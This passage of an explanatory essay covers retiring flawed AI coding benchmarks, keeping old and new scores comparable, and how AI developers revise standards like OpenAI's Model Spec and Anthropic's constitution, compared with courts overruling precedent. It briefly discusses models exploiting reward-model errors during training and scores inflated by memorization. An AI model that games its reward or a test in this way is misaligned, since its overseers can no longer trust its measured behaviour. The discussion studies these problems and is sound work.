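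Their sample reports, which use real flaws but invented decisions, show how notice could work. One announces in May 2025 that the faulty parts of the original SWE-bench will be deprecated in November. Another gives users of a smaller version, SWE-bench Lite, three months' notice. This gives a buyer time, for example, to rewrite a contract that specifies a minimum score. But flawed scores keep circulating in the meantime, so a long notice period makes more sense for a test that has become too easy than for one that misranks models.

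The sample report on the original SWE-bench recommends SWE-bench Verified as the alternative. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified three months after the report's imaginary deadline for switching to it. The procedure requires evidence against the old benchmark, but its reporting requirements do not include an audit of the replacement. Justice Sotomayor criticized this kind of omission in *Slaughter*.

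### Making old and new scores comparable

The main loss from retiring a benchmark is the ability to compare new results with past ones. A researcher who has plotted SWE-bench Verified scores since 2024 cannot add a DeepSWE score to the same line. A buyer who required a score of 70% on the old test has to work out the equivalent on the new one. Developers can no longer easily show how much a new model improves on one they released a year ago.

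Running the old models on the new test can restore much of this. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that benchmarks are easier to replace than training data because developers can run existing models on a new test immediately, without retraining them. When CAIS moved to SWE-bench Pro, it tested models as far back as GPT-4o in the same way, producing a new record that covers about two years.

Scores are comparable only if the testers also keep the set-up the same. A model works on code through a scaffold, software that lets it read files and run commands. CAIS found that GPT-5.4-mini scored 38.3% with a basic scaffold and 50.7% with OpenAI's own. The smaller GPT-5.4-nano scored 37.4% and 52.1%, so which model scored higher depended on the scaffold. A trend line that mixes scaffolds may show progress that comes from the scaffold rather than the model.

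Re-running older models on a new test has limits. Each model has to attempt hundreds of tasks, and CAIS allowed up to 100 minutes per task. Developers sometimes withdraw old models, so they can't be tested again. The new test may also be so hard that the older models all score close to zero, which hides the differences between them. If the new test fails too, evaluators have to start again, as did anyone who had rebuilt their records on SWE-bench Pro.

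Terminal-Bench 4.1 kept the 66 tasks of version 4.0 and corrected graders that had rejected valid solutions. Artificial Analysis could therefore run the new graders on the saved results of each attempt. Artificial Analysis kept the old score where the new graders could not read a result, or where the change came only from random variation in grading.

Statistics can connect two tests even when some models have taken only one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places the capabilities of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale, a method that also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used measure of AI progress. A simple formula of this type is

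expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty)).

In this invented example, only model B has taken both tests.

| Model | Score on the old test | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% (estimated) |
| B | 73% | 27% |
| C | 88% (estimated) | 50% |

A's score means that its capability equals the old test's difficulty, so we can set both to 0. B's 73% on the old test then puts its capability at 1, and its 27% on the new test puts that test's difficulty at 2. The formula gives the two missing scores. C's capability is 2, twice as far above A's as B's is.

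Errors in the scores that connect the tests carry over into the estimates. Suppose B had memorized some of the old test and would otherwise have scored 62%. The new test's difficulty would then be about 1.5, and A's estimated score on it would be 18%. The method also assumes that both tests measure much the same ability, which is doubtful when one consists of small repairs and the other of large projects. Adding models and benchmarks reduces the effect of any one bad score, but not the effect of a fault that most of the tests share.

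Readers can use version numbers to see which scores are comparable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives a three-part version number to the group's own method of running the benchmark. When Epoch upgraded the scaffold, the test environment and the limits on model output in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It numbered the new method 2.0.0, retested key models and left earlier results out of its main graph. Smaller changes that it did not expect to affect scores became 2.0.1, 2.0.2 and 2.0.3.

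San Joaquin and colleagues propose showing the version beside the benchmark's name wherever anyone cites a score, and assuming that a model tested before a change took the earlier version. Artificial Analysis published eight versions of its coding index between May and November 2026, so a score without a version number could refer to any of several sets of tests.

### Should OpenAI have waited for a tested replacement?

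OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for four and a half months before retracting the recommendation. People who followed it had to adapt their software, retest their models and explain the new scores, and then abandon the results. OpenAI might have spared them this work if it had done the audit that led to the retraction in February.

SWE-bench Pro was likely to have broken tasks, because two earlier sets of tasks taken from pull requests had turned out to contain many unfair tests, even though 93 programmers had screened one of those sets. About 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are known to be broken, compared with 16.4% in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark it replaced. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's software screened every task in SWE-bench Pro, while the earlier audit covered only the hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

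But OpenAI could have dropped the old benchmark without recommending a new one, as it did in July. Suppose, using invented numbers, that relying on a bad test does its users 5 units of harm a month, having no shared test does them 3 units a month, and each switch does them 10. Suppose also that auditing the replacement takes four months. An unaudited replacement has some chance of being as bad as the old test, in which case users would discover this after four months and switch again to a sound one.

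| Choice | Cost if the replacement has a 50% chance of being bad | Cost if the chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old test during the audit, then switch | 30 | 30 |
| Drop the old test now, then switch after the audit | 22 | 22 |
| Switch now without an audit | 25 | 19 |

In this example, switching at once is best only if the chance of a bad replacement is below 40%. Dropping the benchmark at once is better than keeping it if a bad benchmark does more harm than having none. SWE-bench Verified probably met that condition for comparisons of the strongest models, because the remaining differences in their scores depended so heavily on unfair tests and memorization. Dropping a benchmark is also easy to reverse, because its tasks remain available.

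A developer of small models that score around 40% on SWE-bench Verified can still learn something from it, because flawed tasks account for a smaller share of those models' failures than of stronger models' failures. San Joaquin and colleagues would therefore make deprecation lists specific to a use. Similarly, Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still lists its results.

Long testing also has a drawback, because coding benchmarks do not stay useful for long. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so a four-month audit after its release would have used up half of that time. Developers can avoid the delay by testing a benchmark before they publish it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how the AI company Cognition did this. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They tried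 to pass their own tests with deliberately bad solutions, then wrote valid solutions that differed from the official one to check whether the tests wrongly rejected them. Cognition keeps the tasks private to limit contamination.

The 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours of work, at 40 hours each. Cognition, which also makes a coding agent, reports from its own measurements that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro does. Cognition released FrontierCode in June 2026, and by November its leaderboard had already moved to version 2.0, with 132 tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists the older version separately and labels it "Not enough info."

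Careful testing makes a bad replacement less likely, but, as with MMLU, the flaws that remain matter more as models improve. The 82 unfair tasks in SWE-bench Verified could have caused at most a quarter of GPT-4o's failures, but up to 86% of the failures of a model that scored 80.9%. OpenAI also says that AI agents now make such flaws easier to find, because they can inspect every task, test and failed attempt at a depth that used to be too expensive. Auditors in 2024 did not have that help, so a benchmark that passed its first review needs another as scores rise.

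## Who revises AI standards, and how far the comparison with courts holds

The company whose models an AI standard covers is often the one that decides when a benchmark needs another review or a labeling guideline needs rewriting. A supreme court also reviews its own past decisions, but it waits for other people to bring cases, cannot try out a new rule first, and has no product to sell. These differences affect how readily a developer should change a standard.

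### Rules, cases and training data

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo compares judges with AI models. A judge looks for patterns in earlier decisions and extends them to a new case, much as a language model extends patterns in its training data to a new prompt. When several answers fit the past equally well, a judge chooses on grounds such as justice or policy, while a developer trains the model to prefer answers that reflect chosen values. Caputo asks how much the past should bind the present in both fields.

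Caputo borrows from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who identified rules and precedents as two ways of telling people in advance how to behave. Neither works well alone. A rule against vehicles in a park is unclear until examples show what counts as a vehicle, and past cases give little guidance until someone works out which facts mattered.

In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, people write a list of principles, and an AI model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. Those judgments serve as labels. Caputo points out that a change to the principles can spread quickly through such a system, whereas human labelers would have to learn a new policy and relabel many answers. Revision therefore takes less work, but the system also loses a possible safeguard, because people who struggle to apply a bad guideline may object to it before they have labeled thousands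 of answers.

### A test of following past decisions

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether past decisions guide people and AI models better than written guidelines do. They recruited 35 members of three Reddit forums to decide whether to keep or remove comments. Another 60 people rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5.

For each new item, software retrieved the 15 past items with the most similar text. The participant marked each as a precedent or as not applying, and the software derived a decision from the chosen precedents. Language models did the same task separately. In the comparison condition, people and models worked from written guidelines instead. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the earlier decision of the forum or of raters with the relevant background.

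The table shows the gain in accuracy over written guidelines, in percentage points. In the last column, participants reviewed the same past cases but did not have to follow them.

| Whose decisions they tried to match | People bound by precedents | Language model bound by precedents | People free to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games forum | 16.0 | 32.9 | No clear gain |
| Coronavirus forum | 23.3 | 23.9 | No clear gain |
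| AmItheAsshole forum | 3.3 (may be chance) | 10.6 (may be chance) | 20.0 |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 | No clear gain |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts and been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 | No clear gain |

In four of the five groups, showing people earlier cases made little difference unless the cases they had accepted as precedents also determined the result. When people were free to depart from those precedents, they seem to have done so often enough to lose the benefit. The exception was the fifth group, AmItheAsshole, where users ask whether they behaved badly. Chen and Zhang suspect that there was less for precedents to clarify there because the moderators tolerated doubtful posts.

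The experiment supports using precedent to make decisions consistent, but it cannot show when to abandon a precedent. Chen and Zhang took both the precedents and the correct answers from the same body of past decisions, which they treated as reliable. If a forum's moderators had wrongly removed every invitation to join a chat server, a participant who recognized the mistake would have scored worse than one who followed the removals. Chen and Zhang also note that a community's norms shift as its membership changes, so a developer who used this method for years would need some way to retire old cases.

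### How OpenAI and Anthropic revise their written standards

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The first version appeared in 2024 and a second major version in February 2025, when OpenAI said it would not write a blog post for every later update. The table lists five updates within 14 months, drawn from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

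| Date | Main changes | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Rules for models that take actions; clearer ranking of instructions | To keep up with models that do more than chat |
| 27 October 2025 | More guidance on mental distress and emotional reliance | To support users' well-being |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | To suit teenagers' stage of development |
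| 18 August 2026 | Guidance on false premises; some old guidance removed | To clarify the text and drop outdated advice |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganization around five values; most detailed style guidance retired | To help models use judgment where instructions are silent |

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from several departments approve the final text. Most changes respond to public feedback, problems staff notice, new company policies or new products. OpenAI wants the document to stay open to revision "without turning into an unstable moving target."

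The release notes give a purpose for most changes, but they include no dissenting views or figures on how often the old guidance had failed. OpenAI sometimes explains more elsewhere. For example, the Spec once advised models to show their work before answering a hard calculation. OpenAI says newer models learn to do this in training, so the advice is no longer needed. Courts reason in the same way when they overrule a precedent because circumstances have changed.

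Readers can check what changed in OpenAI's Model Spec because old versions stay online under their own dates. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor, using a document that marked the differences. He found the two similar in philosophy and practice, though the new version is organized differently. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

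Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude, its AI model, in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the new constitution is 84 pages long and written primarily for Claude. OpenAI, by contrast, writes its Spec mainly for people.

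*Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the constitution explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. Those reasons help a reader judge the current text, but they do not necessarily explain why Anthropic changed a particular earlier principle. The Decoder reports that Anthropic calls the constitution a "living document" and sought comments from outside experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier Claude models.

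Both companies have moved from detailed instructions toward general values, which makes some changes harder to see. Caputo describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model one broad principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model detected harmful content better than one trained on human feedback, but more specific principles gave the researchers finer control. How a model applies a broad principle depends on its training data, so new data could change what the principle means in practice without anyone editing its text. OpenAI argues that published rules restrain change because the company has to make any change explicit, but that restraint weakens as the rules become more general.

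A developer acts more like a legislature than a court when it writes and amends these documents, because it can change the text at any time without waiting for a case or finding a special justification. It acts more like a court when it applies the text to individual answers. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on writing such documents.

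Neither Caputo's essay nor Chen and Zhang's experiment measures how readily a developer should discard a standard, so the arguments below are inferences from how courts and developers work.

### Trying a new standard beside the old one

An AI developer can score the same answers with an old and a new reward model and keep the one that works better. A court cannot judge the same driver under two conflicting rules to compare them. States can try different rules, but each litigant is subject to only one. A developer can also keep an old language model available while people get used to its successor. In May 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users 90 days' notice that it would retire its o3 model and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. The retirements applied only to ChatGPT and did not affect businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models.

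An overlap is a reason to revise more readily, because it gives people time to adapt and can expose problems while the developer can still go back. In the worked example of overruling, the court faced total losses of 40, including a reliance loss of 25, so it had to be more than 70% sure that the old rule was wrong. If an overlap halved the reliance loss, the total would fall to 27.5, and the court would need to be only more than 57.5% sure.

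The best objection to using two standards at once is that people can choose the one that suits them. A company whose model scores 70% on an old benchmark and 55% on its replacement will be tempted to advertise the 70%. Overlaps can also be too short to help. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days. An overlap works better if it is long enough for people to adapt, it has a fixed end date, and anyone who reports one score must also report the other.

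### Errors that training finds

People challenge a legal rule when they expect a lawsuit to be worth its cost. Mark Janus needed an advocacy group's lawyers to challenge union fees, and many other legal errors go unchallenged. Training against a reward model exploits its errors without extra effort, so an error can change a model's behavior in a single run, while litigants might take decades to expose one in a legal rule. This is a reason to correct a reward model sooner than a court would correct a rule with the same number of errors.

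But training will exploit the replacement's errors just as thoroughly. A developer knows some of the old reward model's faults and can test for them, while the new one may have faults that nobody has looked for. This is a strong reason not to replace a whole reward model over a few known errors. It is a weaker reason not to add correct labels or check some of the scores during training, because both leave most of the old standard in place.

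The difference matters less for a benchmark that developers use only to measure models, unless they start choosing training methods based on how the methods affect the score.

### Finding errors without a losing party

Stephen Kimble lost his royalties under *Brulotte*, so he had a reason to pay lawyers to attack the precedent. When a labeler prefers the wrong answer, there is no losing party to challenge the label. A user who later gets bad advice can complain about it, but can't know which label contributed to it. To find such errors, the developer has to commission an audit or wait for an outsider with its own motive, such as a company launching a rival benchmark.

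A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a standard is sound. Suppose a developer thinks a guideline has a 50% chance of being seriously flawed. If users would report such a flaw within a year only 10% of the time, a year without reports lowers that chance to 47%. If the developer instead ran an audit that would catch the flaw 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing would lower the chance from 50% to 17%. An old standard deserves little deference if nobody has checked it. Developers should be more willing to revise such a standard than courts are to revisit a rule that has survived repeated challenges by well-funded opponents.

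Public standards do attract challengers, however. A company that scores badly on a benchmark has a strong reason to look for errors in it, but little reason to report errors that raise its own score. Outsiders cannot examine a developer's private labels.

Commissioned audits also show how often a rule works badly better than lawsuits do, because litigants bring only the cases worth fighting over. An auditor can sample labels at random and estimate the error rate for the whole collection, so a developer can know more about its own standard than a court usually knows about a precedent. The developer should consult such an audit before making a large change, and leave the standard alone if the audit finds little wrong.

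### When the developer benefits from the change

Judges normally have to step aside from a case in which they have a financial interest. A developer revising its own standards cannot do so, even though those standards affect its sales and reputation. One aim of the October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm so that it could continue to operate. The Spec also committed OpenAI to optimizing answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue. This public commitment restrains the company, but the company also writes and approves any amendment to it.

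Even accurate corrections can favor the company that makes them. Suppose an answer key contains ten errors. Five raise a company's score by one point each and five lower it by the same amount, so they cancel out. If the company corrects only the five that lower its score, every correction is right, but the score ends up five points too high.

This conflict of interest is a reason to require stronger justification for changes that benefit the company proposing them. Requiring it for every change would also protect errors that make the company look better than it should, because the company could defend them in the name of stability. The conflict of interest is therefore a better argument for outside review than for revising less often.

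Public consultation gives outsiders some influence. Caputo describes how Anthropic asked about 1,000 people to propose and vote on principles for a constitution. The resulting constitution had 75 principles and overlapped with the company's own by about half. A model trained on it performed as well as the original model on standard tests and showed less bias. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had fully adopted the results of such exercises when Caputo wrote, though the September 2025 update to OpenAI's Model Spec included changes based on public input. Outsiders could make suggestions to both companies but could not block or require changes.

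### Labels without reasons

A preference label may record only that one answer was preferred to another, without the reasons a judge's opinion would give. Chen and Zhang had participants mark which past cases applied but did not have them explain why, because writing a full argument for each case would have taken too much work.

When a label comes without reasons, a reviewer cannot assess the quality of the reasoning behind it, which is one of the main factors the U.S. Supreme Court considers in deciding whether to overrule a precedent. If a labeler rejected a medical answer, the reviewer may not know whether the labeler found it too long, too blunt or wrong about a dose. There is therefore less reason to keep an unexplained label than a reasoned decision, and a developer should be more willing to change the label when a better-informed reviewer disagrees.

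The best objection is that the reviewer may have missed something. If the first labeler noticed the wrong dose and the second did not, the correction replaces a good label with a bad one, and the next reviewer will have two unexplained labels. The risk is smaller if several people have labeled the answer independently and most of them disagree with the original label. A written explanation helps more, though judges and labelers can both give reasons afterward that had little to do with their decisions.

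Researchers at the University of Washington tried recording experts' reasons without asking for full opinions. In their project, as Caputo describes it, legal experts compared possible AI responses to questions, including one about a mobile game company's legal strategy. They discussed why they preferred one response and what would have changed their minds, such as learning that many of the company's users were minors. The researchers then varied those facts to create new cases. Someone who later doubts one of the experts' judgments can see which facts it depended on.

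That would be expensive for a collection of 100,000 labels. A cheaper measure is to store the version of the guideline each labeler followed, so the developer knows which labels to recheck if it later rejects an instruction.
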